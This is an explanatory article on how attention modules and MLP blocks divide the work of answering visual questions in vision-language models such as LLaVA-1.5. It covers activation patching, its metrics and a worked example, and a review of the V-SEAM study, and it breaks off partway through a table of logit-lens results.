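# Attention modules and MLP blocks in vision-language models: which carries the visual cue and which decides the answer

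## What do attention modules and MLP blocks do in a vision-language model?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and produces text. The common design joins an image encoder to a large language model through a small connecting network, which *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) calls a bridge module. The language model is by far the largest part. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) reports that it accounts for more than 95% of the parameters in LLaVA-1.5 7B, an open model that appears in many interpretability studies. The language model is a transformer, a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between positions in the input, and a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron)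 block, which transforms the vector at each position separately.

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, concluded from interventions on two VLMs that attention modules mainly capture salient cues that inform the answer, such as colour, and that MLP blocks play a key role in producing the final decision. Part of this claim follows from the transformer architecture and would hold for any transformer, but the rest needs experimental evidence. We can tell the two parts apart by following one question, "Is the shirt red?", through LLaVA-1.5.

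### From the photograph to the visual tokens

The image encoder in LLaVA-1.5 is CLIP-ViT-L-336px, a vision transformer trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. It divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 pixels on a side. Each patch becomes a vector, and the encoder's 24 layers update all the vectors together. Attention in these layers lets each vector take in information from every other patch, so the vector for a patch of sleeve may already contain information about the rest of the shirt or the person wearing it.

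A projector then maps each of the 576 vectors into the space of the language model's word vectors. The resulting vectors, called visual tokens, represent parts of the image and enter the language model alongside the word tokens. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which uses a two-layer MLP as its projector instead of the first LLaVA's single linear layer. The projector sits outside the language model and is not one of the MLP blocks that V-SEAM's claim concerns. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes two stages of training. The first trains only the projector, on pairs of images and captions, and keeps the encoder and the language model fixed. The second fine-tunes on instructions about images and also adjusts the language model.

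The words of the question and a short instruction about format follow the visual tokens. In a similar example from Liu and colleagues, a model asked for the colour of a man's shirt replied, "The man is wearing a yellow shirt." When they added "Answer the question using a single word or phrase", it replied "Yellow." This instruction is convenient for interpretability work because it puts the whole answer into the first word the model generates. Researchers can then study a single prediction, made at the last token of the prompt.

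### The residual stream

The language model in LLaVA-1.5 7B is Vicuna-7B, which has 32 layers, as *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) sets out. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, write the update that each layer performs as

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) is the output of that layer's attention module, and m(l) is the output of its MLP block. The equation applies at every position, whether it holds a visual token or a word. Attention comes first within a layer, so the input to the MLP block is h(l−1) + a(l), apart from a normalisation step.

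The running vector is called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every attention module and MLP block takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. Information that one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons remove information by adding its negative to the stream.

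After 32 updates, the last token's vector is the sum of 65 vectors: its starting vector, 32 attention outputs and 32 MLP outputs.

### Why only attention can bring the image to the last token

An attention module consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, and the module's output is the sum of theirs. For a given position i, a head computes a weight A(i, j) for every position j up to and including i. The weight depends on how well a "query" vector derived from position i matches a "key" vector derived from position j, and the weights for one position add up to 1. The head then outputs

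O · [A(i, 1) · V · h(1) + A(i, 2) · V · h(2) + … + A(i, i) · V · h(i)]

where h(j) now stands for the vector at position j, and V and O are matrices that the head has learned. V extracts part of the vector at the source, and O turns the weighted mixture into something to add at the destination. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the choice of source and the choice of content are separate. The weights settle from which positions information comes, while V and O settle what part of it arrives and in what form.

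The sum stops at i because a causal mask sets the weights for all later positions to zero. In LLaVA the visual tokens come before the question, so the question cannot affect them. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) notes that their vectors therefore depend on the image alone. At each of the 32 layers, the patches of a shirt have the same vectors whether the user asks about its colour or its buttons. The model can pick out the shirt's colour as relevant only at the positions of the question and after it, including through the attention weights that those positions give to the image.

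An MLP block processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

Suppose that the last token gave zero attention weight to every other position in every layer. It starts as the vector for the final piece of the prompt, which is identical for every photograph. The attention and MLP outputs at that position would then depend only on this vector in every layer, and the model would give the same answer for a red shirt, a blue shirt and a blank image. Elhage and colleagues describe the extreme case, a transformer with no layers, which can predict the next token only from the current one. Any difference that the shirt's colour makes to the answer must therefore enter the last token through the attention output a(l) in at least one layer. The MLP blocks at that position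 can work only on the starting vector and what attention has brought in.

Colour information may pass directly from the shirt's visual tokens to the last token, or it may go first to the word "shirt" in the question and then to the last token. Each move between positions requires an attention module, and MLP blocks can transform the information at every position it reaches.

### Logits and the logit lens

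After the final layer, the model multiplies the last token's vector by an unembedding matrix, which holds one set of weights for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. The ratio between the probabilities of "yes" and "no" therefore depends only on the difference between their logits, and a lead of 2 makes "yes" about 7.4 times as likely as "no". For a question such as "Is the shirt red?", where the answer will be one of these two words, the decision is the sign of the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no".

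Because multiplication by the unembedding matrix is linear, the yes-minus-no difference is also a sum of 65 terms, one for each vector in the last token's residual stream, up to the scaling applied by the final normalisation. A block's direct contribution is the amount by which its own output pushes towards "yes" or "no". A block can also contribute indirectly, by supplying information that a later block uses. In the purest form of the V-SEAM account, an attention module would deliver the colour red to the last token without pushing towards either answer, and an MLP block in a later layer would combine that colour with the colour in the question and push hard towards "yes".

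However, a block may push towards "yes" whatever the picture shows, and so add to the difference without responding to the shirt. The first LLaVA tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions in general, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a lack of such questions in its training data.

The logit lens applies the same unembedding matrix to an intermediate vector h(l), as if it were the final one, to see which tokens get the highest logits. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the version for visual tokens, which assigns each image patch a probability distribution over words at each layer. Neo and colleagues used the lens on 170 photographs with large objects. In the best layer for each image, on average around layer 26, 23.7% of the positions covering the object yielded the object's name. Some readings were more specific. For example,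 a patterned sweater produced "diam", apparently the beginning of "diamond". They were surprised that the method worked at all, since nobody had trained LLaVA to predict words at visual positions. In an example from *Encoded but Unused*, tokens on a plate yield nothing recognisable in the early layers, then "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward.

The logit lens also works on a(l) or m(l) separately, and Wang and colleagues used it this way to compare the two kinds of block. The lens produces plausible next words, which may differ from what a vector encodes. *LatentLens* (2026) reports a visual token that its own method matched with "couch" and the logit lens matched with "so potato".

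### Models that use cross-attention

LLaVA places the image in the same sequence as the words, and ordinary self-attention does the mixing. BLIP, an earlier model, keeps the two apart. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *BLIP*, inserted a cross-attention layer between the self-attention layer and the feed-forward network in every block of the text encoder. In cross-attention the queries come from the text positions and the keys and values from the image encoder's output, so the image vectors never join the text sequence. The update gains a term:

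h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + c(l) + m(l)

Cross-attention brings in image information through c(l), and self-attention can only redistribute it. The argument about transport still holds, although a different module brings the information in. But the heads may not have the same functions in both designs. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) reports different functions for BLIP's cross-attention heads and LLaVA's self-attention heads.

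InstructBLIP, the second model in V-SEAM, is harder to classify. Wang and colleagues divide VLMs into a cross-attention group and a projection group and say that they examine both. In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction, and define the first family by cross-attention layers that feed the image into each layer of the language model. InstructBLIP applies cross-attention in the Q-Former, a separate component between the image encoder and the language model, rather than in layers of this kind. In the Q-Former, a set of learned query vectors gathers information from the encoder's output, and a linear projection then passes the results to the language model (Dai, Li and colleagues, *InstructBLIP*, 2023). There are 32 of these vectors, compared with LLaVA's 576 visual tokens (*DeepInsert*,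 2025). In *BLIP-2* (2023), the design that InstructBLIP extends, the projected vectors go before the text, much like LLaVA's visual tokens.

V-SEAM compares attention modules with MLP blocks inside the language model, and that part of InstructBLIP is built like LLaVA's. The 7B version of InstructBLIP uses Vicuna-7B, as LLaVA does. Because the two language models are so similar, agreement between InstructBLIP and LLaVA gives little reason to expect the same result in a model like BLIP.

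The models differ in two ways that bear on the question. Dai and colleagues feed the user's instruction into InstructBLIP's Q-Former as well as the language model, so the visual tokens already depend on what the user asked, and part of the cue selection may happen before the language model's first layer. They also kept the language model frozen throughout training, so its MLP blocks never adapted to images and must have learned from text whatever they contribute to answering "Is the shirt red?"

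### What the architecture leaves open

LLaVA's design means that attention must bring the image to the last token, so no experiment could overturn that finding. A study showing that attention outputs at that position depend on a shirt's colour confirms a property of the design. The design does not determine what attention delivers, which could be the shirt's colour or a finished verdict, or which block turns the colour into a verdict.

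Several arrangements could satisfy the update equation. In one, heads carry "red" to the last token, where an MLP block compares it with the question and writes "yes". In another, the comparison happens earlier, at the word "red" in the question. Attention brings the shirt's colour to that word, an MLP block there detects the match, and a head in a later layer carries the result to the last token. Attention would then supply the push towards "yes" at the last token, even though an MLP block had made the comparison.

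A head could also make the comparison by itself. If its query contains the colour in the question and its keys contain the colours of the patches, a red shirt gets a large attention weight when the question asks about red, and the head's output can raise the logit for "yes" directly. Elhage and colleagues analysed small transformers without MLP blocks, in which the heads directly raise and lower the logits of possible next tokens. Whether LLaVA answers a colour question this way or in one of the other ways depends on its learned weights. Finding out requires changing the output of one block at one position and measuring how the logits change.

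## How does causal tracing measure what one block contributes?

In causal tracing, also called activation patching, researchers run a model on two inputs that lead to different answers, copy one internal activation from the first run into the second, and measure how much the answer changes. The method began as a statistical tool for separating the paths by which a treatment affects an outcome, and was later applied to language models and then to VLMs.

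### From aspirin to attention heads

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied that method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They explain it with an example from Judea Pearl, in which a drug gives some patients a headache, these patients take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, the mediator. In a language model, the input corresponds to the drug, the next word to the patient's health, and a neuron or an attention head to the aspirin. A patient either takes the drug or does not, but researchers can run the same sentence through a model under any number of interventions and observe every outcome.

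Their test case was gender bias in GPT-2. In their example, the prompt "The nurse said that" gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. Writing y for this ratio and z for the mediator, they defined three effects as proportional changes:

total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1

indirect effect = y(nurse, with z from the "man" run) / y(nurse) − 1

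direct effect = y(man, with z from the "nurse" run) / y(nurse) − 1

The total effect in the example is about 92.6. To find the indirect effect, the researchers use activation patching: they feed the model the "nurse" sentence but set one component, the mediator, to the value it takes for "man". The direct effect is the part of the input's influence that bypasses the mediator.

In GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads had as large an effect as changing all of them. The heads also acted fairly independently. Across several sizes of GPT-2, the sum of their separate effects differed from their joint effect by 0.7% to 11.3%. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the separate effects of the neurons added up to 4.0, while changing all of them at once had an effect of 112.3. Whether the scores of single components add up to anything meaningful therefore has to be checked in each case.

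### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used the method to find where a language model recalls facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They took 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, completed correctly. They corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the word vectors of its subject ("The Space Needle"). The average probability of the right word fell from 27.0% to 8.47%, a total effect they give as 18.6 percentage points. They then restored clean activations at each layer and position in turn and recorded how much of the lost probability returned.

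The effect of restoring the residual stream stood out at the last token in the late layers and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The late-layer effect was expected, because restoring the final vector at the last token restores the answer completely. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject after layer 15 gained 8.7 points on average.

Meng and colleagues also patched attention and MLP outputs separately. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs raised the probability of the correct answer by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where restoring its outputs around layer 32 raised the probability from 8.47% to 16.5%, a gain of about 8 points.

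They then checked whether the early site depended on its MLP blocks. They recorded each MLP block's output at the subject's last token in the corrupted run, then restored the clean residual stream at that token as before while holding the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values, so the blocks could not respond to the restored vector. States restored in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states restored in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values produced no such pattern. This is stronger evidence than the gap between 6.6 and 1.6 because it shows that the restored information's effect on the answer depended on the middle MLP blocks.

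Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLP blocks recall properties of the subject and that attention in later layers copies the result to the last token. V-SEAM describes the opposite order for images, with attention supplying the cue and MLP blocks then deciding the answer. But the tasks differ, since GPT-2 XL has to retrieve a fact from its weights, whereas a VLM can find the colour of a shirt in its input.

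Individual cases can also differ from the averages. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive position was the first word of the name, not the last. In two larger models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, the overall pattern was similar, but attention in the first layers contributed more visibly at the subject's last token.

### The three runs with an image

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, credit Palit and colleagues with introducing activation patching for the text decoder of VLMs in 2023. Two years later, Lin and colleagues still found its use in multimodal models relatively limited. The procedure itself needs little adaptation. For the question "Is the shirt red?", it works as follows:

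1. In the clean run, the model receives a photograph of a red shirt and answers "yes". The researchers store the output of every attention module and MLP block at every position.
2. In the corrupted run, the model receives the same question with an altered image, for example one in which the shirt is green. It answers "no".
3. In the patched run, the model receives the green shirt again. When the computation reaches the chosen block, the researchers overwrite its output with the stored one from the clean run. All later layers then run as usual.

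Images are easier to replace than text. LLaVA-1.5 turns every image into the same number of visual tokens, so each position in one run has an exact counterpart in the other. Replacement text must have the same number of tokens as the original.

Because the later layers recompute in the third step, the score includes everything they do with the restored output. That output also depends on all the earlier computation in the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that patching a component in layer N can restore the answer even if the important computation happened in layer N − 1, because the stored activation already contains the result. An MLP block in layer 20 can therefore score high even if an attention module in layer 12 determined the answer.

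### Which component, how many layers and which positions

Researchers can patch the whole residual stream at one position, the output of one attention module or MLP block, or something smaller, such as a single head or neuron. Patching the residual stream replaces the sum of everything added at that position so far. Patching one block's output replaces only one term in that sum and leaves the rest corrupted, so its score is usually much smaller.

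Meng and colleagues found that restoring the output of a single MLP block or attention module at one position had a negligible effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. Their figures of 6.6 and 1.6 points come from these ten-layer windows. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that the peak effect for windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers in GPT-2 XL was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. They suggest that patching several layers together keeps corrupted information from flowing between them, and that some layers may do jointly what none of them does alone. Wang and colleagues, in V-SEAM, and Li and colleagues score one layer at a time, which avoids this inflation but may miss effects that depend on several layers together.

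Studies differ more in which positions they restore or patch. Wang and colleagues restore the positions that the image edit changed. Li and colleagues divide the input into seven groups, including the visual tokens that show the object, the word that names it and the last token, and restore one group at a time. Lietzow and colleagues patch only the last token. The same MLP block can score very differently under these schemes. Once attention has moved the shirt's colour to the question, restoring the colour at the visual tokens no longer changes the answer, but a patch at the last token may still have a large effect. A comparison between attention and MLP blocks therefore holds only for the positions tested.

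### Which direction to patch

The procedure above copies clean activations into the corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. In the reverse procedure, noising, researchers copy corrupted activations into the clean run and see which ones change the answer. The two procedures can pick out different components.

Heimersheim and Nanda show this with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and an MLP neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Restoring the head's output has no effect because "Peace" is still missing, but restoring the neuron's output brings the answer back. Denoising therefore finds only the neuron, even though the neuron needs the head's output to work, while noising finds both.

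When components are redundant, noising misses some that denoising finds. Suppose two heads each deliver the colour red, and a later block pushes towards "yes" if it receives red from either. Restoring one head in the green run is enough to change the answer, so denoising finds both heads. Corrupting one head in the red run does not change the answer, because the other head still delivers red.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derived the exact difference between the two scores. If Y is the output that the researchers measure, then

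noising effect − denoising effect = Y(clean) − Y(clean input, corrupted block) − Y(corrupted input, clean block) + Y(corrupted)

This quantity is an interaction, which measures how much the block's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. It is zero when the later layers simply add the block's contribution to everything else. Otherwise, how large it can be depends on how far the change of input moves the block and the rest of the model, and how sharply the later computation curves between those states.

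The interaction can be large. In one standard task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with the name that has appeared only once. On this task, the attention head L9H9 scored 2.575 logits under denoising, ranking first of the 144 heads, but 0.294 under noising, ranking twelfth. When the clean and corrupted prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, denoising and noising gave almost identical rankings of GPT-2 small's heads, with a correlation of 0.996. On the names task in GPT-2 medium, with unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the correlation was as low as 0.15. Recolouring a shirt is closer to the singular-plural change, so there is reason to expect smaller interactions, although Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested only language models.

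Wang and colleagues patch in the denoising direction, as do Li and colleagues. Lietzow and colleagues patch in both directions between two runs that use the same image but different questions.

### Which examples to include

A patch can restore an answer only if the corruption has changed it, so researchers usually filter their examples. Wang and colleagues keep the questions that a model answers correctly with the original image and differently with the edited one. Meng and colleagues used only facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. Lietzow and colleagues study images of objects in unusual colours. They keep a picture of a blue strawberry, for example, only if the model answers "blue" when asked about the picture and "red" when asked what colour strawberries usually are.

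This filtering makes the scores easier to measure but narrows what they describe. LLaVA-NeXT, one of the models Lietzow and colleagues studied, gave the usual colour in only 21.7% of the conflict cases, so its results come from a minority of the images. In V-SEAM, the filter excludes questions on which the model keeps its answer after the edit, perhaps because it relied on a tendency to answer "yes" or on some other part of the picture. Scores from the remaining questions measure how the model uses colour when colour determines its answer, but not how often that happens.

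### How to score the change

Let r be the answer in the clean run and r′ the answer in the corrupted run, here "yes" and "no". Meng and colleagues measured the change in probability:

P_patched(r) − P_corrupted(r)

Probabilities are easy to understand but respond unevenly to changes in the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. Probabilities also cannot fall below zero, which hides components that work against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. When they measured probability, they missed a head that earlier work had shown to be harmful, but they found it when they measured the logit difference.

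Wang and colleagues use the logit gain of the correct answer, where ℓ stands for a logit:

ℓ_patched(r) − ℓ_corrupted(r)

Averaging the logit gain over all N questions gives each kind of block a causal score at each layer. The logit gain has no lower limit, but it does not account for the competing answer. A patch that added 3 to the logits of both "yes" and "no" would score 3 without changing the choice between them. A block could therefore score highly by making short answers more likely in general, so a high score alone does not show that the block decides the answer.

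The logit difference avoids this problem. With D = ℓ(r) − ℓ(r′), the score is

D_patched − D_corrupted

Zhang and Nanda prefer this metric, as do Heimersheim and Nanda. However, a patch that merely damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like a recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

The recovery rate expresses the change as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

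(M_patched − M_corrupted) / (M_clean − M_corrupted)

M can be any of the quantities above. Li and colleagues use the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether an object is in the image. Lietzow and colleagues use a logit difference and call the result a restoration score. A value of 1 means that the patch closes the whole gap, and 0 means that it has no effect, but values below 0 and above 1 are also possible. Logits and probabilities are not linearly related, so a rate of 0.3 in one study need not correspond to 0.3 in the other. V-SEAM's causal scores are in logits and are not scaled by the gap, so their size also depends on how strongly each model responds to the edit.

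Lietzow and colleagues also report the flip rate, the share of examples in which an intervention changes the model's top answer:

flip rate = (number of examples whose top answer changes) / N

Of these metrics, this metric is the closest to what people ordinarily mean by a decision, but it registers only changes that cross the threshold. If five blocks each contribute a fifth of the push towards "yes", patching any one of them may not flip the answer. When the case is close, even a block that contributes very little may flip it.

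The choice of metric can change how important different parts of the model appear, even when the patches are identical. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects of MLP patches across all layers of GPT-2 XL, at the subject's last token and at its middle tokens. The total for the last token was 4.33 times the total for the middle tokens when measured in probability, but 1.22 times when measured in logit difference.

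### Ablation and direct effects

In an ablation, researchers remove a component's output from an ordinary run and check whether the answer changes. They can set the output to zero or replace it with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside the model. For single attention heads, Wang and colleagues substitute the average output of the other heads in the same layer and record the change in the probability of the correct answer.

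Ablation removes everything a component contributes, including functions unrelated to colour. If an MLP block helps the model recognise that the prompt is a question, removing it may make the answer wrong for every shirt. Patching between runs on a red shirt and a green shirt leaves such functions largely intact, because both runs use them in the same way.

Lietzow and colleagues describe patching as a test of sufficiency and ablation as a test of necessity, but both terms need qualification. A successful denoising patch shows that one block's output is enough to restore the answer in a run that still has the same question, the same shirt and otherwise the same picture, but not that the block could produce the answer without them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that such evidence holds on average over the examples and does not rule out that other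 components would do just as well. An ablation that changes the answer shows that the model needed something in the block's output. If the answer stays the same, the block may still contribute, because a later layer may compensate for the loss.

Replacing more components can do less damage. On the names task in GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of 26 important heads with corrupted ones, which lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, because when only the important heads were replaced, the others pushed the output towards the wrong name.

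Patching and ablation both measure a component's total effect, which includes the resulting changes in later blocks. Its direct effect is what remains when those later blocks are held fixed. (Vig and colleagues use "direct effect" differently, to mean the influence of the input that bypasses a component.) When comparing a red shirt with a green one, a block's direct effect is the difference between its direct contributions to the logits in the two runs.

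*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared the direct and total effects of removing a block in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using prompts about facts. For most prompts and layers the direct effect was larger, although one might expect the total effect to be at least as large, since removing a block should also harm the later blocks that rely on it. The two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers.

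The total effect measured by ordinary patching also cannot distinguish between two cases that Heimersheim and Nanda describe. An early block may act only through a later component, or it may act on the output itself while the later component amplifies its signal. Path patching can separate these cases by sending the restored output to only one chosen later component.

### A worked example

A model small enough to calculate by hand shows how far these measures can diverge. An attention module writes a value c to the last token, +1 for a red shirt and −1 for a green one. A later MLP block uses c and adds 2c to the yes-minus-no logit difference. The value c also stays in the residual stream and adds 0.5c by itself. The logit difference is then

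D = 2c + 0.5c

The clean run with the red shirt gives +2.5 and the corrupted run with the green shirt gives −2.5, a gap of 5.

Patching the attention module sets c to +1 in the corrupted run. The MLP block recomputes its output from the new value, and D rises to +2.5. The recovery rate is (2.5 + 2.5) / 5 = 1.0. If the MLP block is patched instead, its contribution becomes +2 but c stays at −1, so D is 2 − 0.5 = +1.5. The recovery rate is then (1.5 + 2.5) / 5 = 0.8.

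To measure attention's direct effect, we set c to +1 but hold the MLP block's contribution at −2. D rises only from −2.5 to −1.5, which is 0.2 of the gap. Nothing comes after the MLP block, so its direct effect equals its total effect, 0.8.

The ablations start from the clean run. Without the MLP block, D is +0.5 and the answer is still "yes". If we remove the attention module instead, c is 0, the MLP block also adds nothing, and D is 0, so the model favors neither answer.

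| Measure | Attention module | MLP block |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Direct effect, as a share of the gap | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Logit difference after removal from the clean run | 0 | +0.5 |
| Answer after removal | no preference | yes |

The recovery rates add up to 1.8 because the part of attention's effect that passes through the MLP block counts in both scores, so they are not shares of the credit for the answer. The direct effects add up to 1 here only because every step in this model is linear. For the same reason, noising gives the same scores as denoising.

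Even in this simple case, the result depends on the metric. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, D = +2.5 corresponds to a 92% probability of "yes" and D = −2.5 to 8%. When recovery is measured in probabilities instead of D, the MLP block's recovery rate rises from 0.8 to 0.87, and attention's direct share falls from 0.2 to 0.13. The two patches have the same flip rate because each changes the answer from "no" to "yes".

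The example also shows that the recovery rate can rise when an intervention only removes information. If we replace attention's output in the green run with zero, the model loses all information about colour and D goes from −2.5 to 0. That counts as a recovery rate of 0.5, although the model has regained no information about the red shirt.

This model follows the V-SEAM account by design, with attention delivering the colour and the MLP block supplying four fifths of the push towards the answer. Yet attention ranks first by recovery rate, the MLP block ranks first by direct effect, and removing the MLP block leaves the answer unchanged. Which block matters depends on the measure, so a causal score can support a claim about which block decides the answer only if the researchers also state what they patched, where they patched it, and what they held fixed.

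## What is the evidence that attention carries the cue and MLP blocks decide?

Wang and colleagues presented V-SEAM at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. Their case for a division of labour rests on two measurements in LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B. They edited photographs so that a correct answer turned wrong, then patched attention and MLP outputs layer by layer to see which of them brought the answer back. They also read the outputs of both kinds of block through the logit lens. (The rest of the paper rescales attention heads to raise accuracy.)

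### Yes/no questions from GQA

The questions come from *GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019), a dataset built from 113,000 photographs. Each photograph has a scene graph, which lists the objects in it, their positions, their attributes (such as colour or material) and the relations between them. A program filled question templates from these graphs to produce about 22 million questions. For questions with the answer "no", it used a plausible decoy, such as green for a red apple, and excluded decoys too close to the truth, such as pink for orange. The most useful features for image editing are the object locations in the graphs and the long answer that each question has alongside its short one. For example, the long answer to "Is there a red apple in the picture?" may be "No, there is an apple, but it is green".

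Wang and colleagues sampled 12,647 yes/no questions, each about a single property or relation. Of these, 1,500 concern colour and 1,300 concern material. Another 4,902 ask whether an animal, a vehicle or an indoor object is present, and 4,945 ask about actions or spatial relations. In each category about half the answers are "yes". Every prompt ends with an instruction to answer "Yes" or "No".

Yes/no questions are easy to guess. In Hudson and Manning's tests, a model given only the text answered 65.8% of the simple yes/no questions correctly, compared with 90.1% for people who saw the picture. A VLM can also get some of them right from the text alone, but V-SEAM's filter removes most of these cases by keeping only questions where the edit makes a correct answer wrong.

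It also shrinks the sample. LLaVA answered 1,142 of the 1,500 colour questions correctly (76.13%), and InstructBLIP answered 1,163 (77.53%). These are upper limits on the number of colour questions that could enter the patching experiment, because the edit must also change the answer. The two models' sets may contain different questions, so a difference between their results may partly reflect a difference in the pictures.

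### Changing one property of a photograph

Wang and colleagues edited the text first. They gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o a few examples from a set of ten they had written by hand, and asked it to change one element of each question, for instance "red" to "green". They checked the results and discarded fewer than 1%, mostly because a word such as "bright" does not name a colour.

Next, the segmentation model SAM traced the outline of the object. PowerPaint, an image-editing model introduced in *A Task is Worth One Word* (2023), then repainted the area inside the outline to match a text prompt, leaving the rest of the photograph unchanged. The researchers inspected the edited pictures too and threw out about 10% because the edit had failed or had changed other parts of the image.

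The image edit cannot always have followed the rewritten question. In one of the hand-written examples, the shirt is black, the original question is "Is the shirt blue?" and the rewritten one is "Is the shirt black?" Painting that shirt black would change nothing. In a sample result for the original question, LLaVA's answer went from "no" to "yes", so the editor must have painted the shirt blue. So when the answer to the original question is "no", the new colour seems to come from that question.

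To check how much of the picture survived, Wang and colleagues compared image-level vectors from LLaVA's image encoder before and after each change. A cosine similarity of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. These are their averages for the colour questions:

| Change to the photograph | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| Local edit of the colour | 0.917 |
| Gaussian noise, weakest to strongest | 0.877 to 0.345 |
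| Redrawing the image with a diffusion model | 0.689 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, weakest to strongest | 0.709 to 0.314 |
| Masking | 0.601 |

The local edit also ranked first for indoor objects (0.897) and actions (0.854). Its lead over the weakest Gaussian noise on colour questions is only 0.04, but noise that weak may well leave the model's answer unchanged, which would make it useless for tracing.

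More than the colour may have changed even when the whole image remains highly similar. PowerPaint generates new content for the region, so a shirt's folds or texture may change along with its colour. Patching scores reflect every difference between the two runs, so the score for a repainted shirt may partly reflect its new texture. Repainting the shirt in its original colour would measure this effect. Even so, repainting isolates the colour far better than masking or heavily blurring the photograph, and this is the strongest part of V-SEAM's design.

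### Which outputs bring the answer back

Wang and colleagues describe the patched positions in two ways. In their method section, they define the patch over the "corrupted tokens", which would most naturally mean the visual tokens, since the photograph is what was edited. In their results, they refer to corrupted question tokens, and their heat maps have one row for each question token and one column for each layer. The question is the same in both runs, but the vectors at its positions differ once attention brings in information from the two different photographs, so patching can restore information there too. Their figures for the last token make sense only if the patch covered the prompt's text positions.

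V-SEAM describes what was patched as the embedding "after" each attention module or MLP block, which could mean either the output of that module or block alone or the whole residual stream once that output has been added. If the researchers had patched the residual stream, scores at the last token would probably climb towards the final layer. The reported scores peak well before it, which suggests that they patched the separate outputs.

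At the last token, the attention output with the largest effect was in layer 16 of LLaVA and layer 13 of InstructBLIP. The MLP output with the largest effect came later, in layer 18 of LLaVA and layer 23 of InstructBLIP. Wang and colleagues conclude that attention contributes more to retrieving meaning in the middle layers and that MLP blocks have more influence on the final decision in deeper layers.

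The heat maps also show that attention and MLP outputs in layers 6 to 12 both had large effects earlier in the prompt, at the word for the thing being asked about, such as "object" in "Is the object red?"

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues patched the visual tokens and the question tokens as two groups. From the changes in the logit, they infer that both models process the picture in layers 0 to 5, align it with the text in layers 6 to 15, and rely on the question token positions after that. The models aligned information about objects first, in roughly layers 5 to 10, and information about attributes and relations in layers 9 to 15.

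There is less patching evidence for colour than the conclusion suggests. The sample prompt for the main heat maps is "Is the object red?", while the supplementary heat maps cover materials, vehicles, animals and spatial relations. Wang and colleagues call the patterns in these four categories highly consistent across the two models, so colour questions probably behave in much the same way. However, they do not break down the peak layers they quote by category.

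### Which words the outputs favour

A patching score measures how much an output matters to the answer and leaves open what the output contains. For that, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to attention and MLP outputs at each layer. Their description of the typical sequence is as follows:

| Layers | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 7 | punctuation, garbled text, word fragments | the same |
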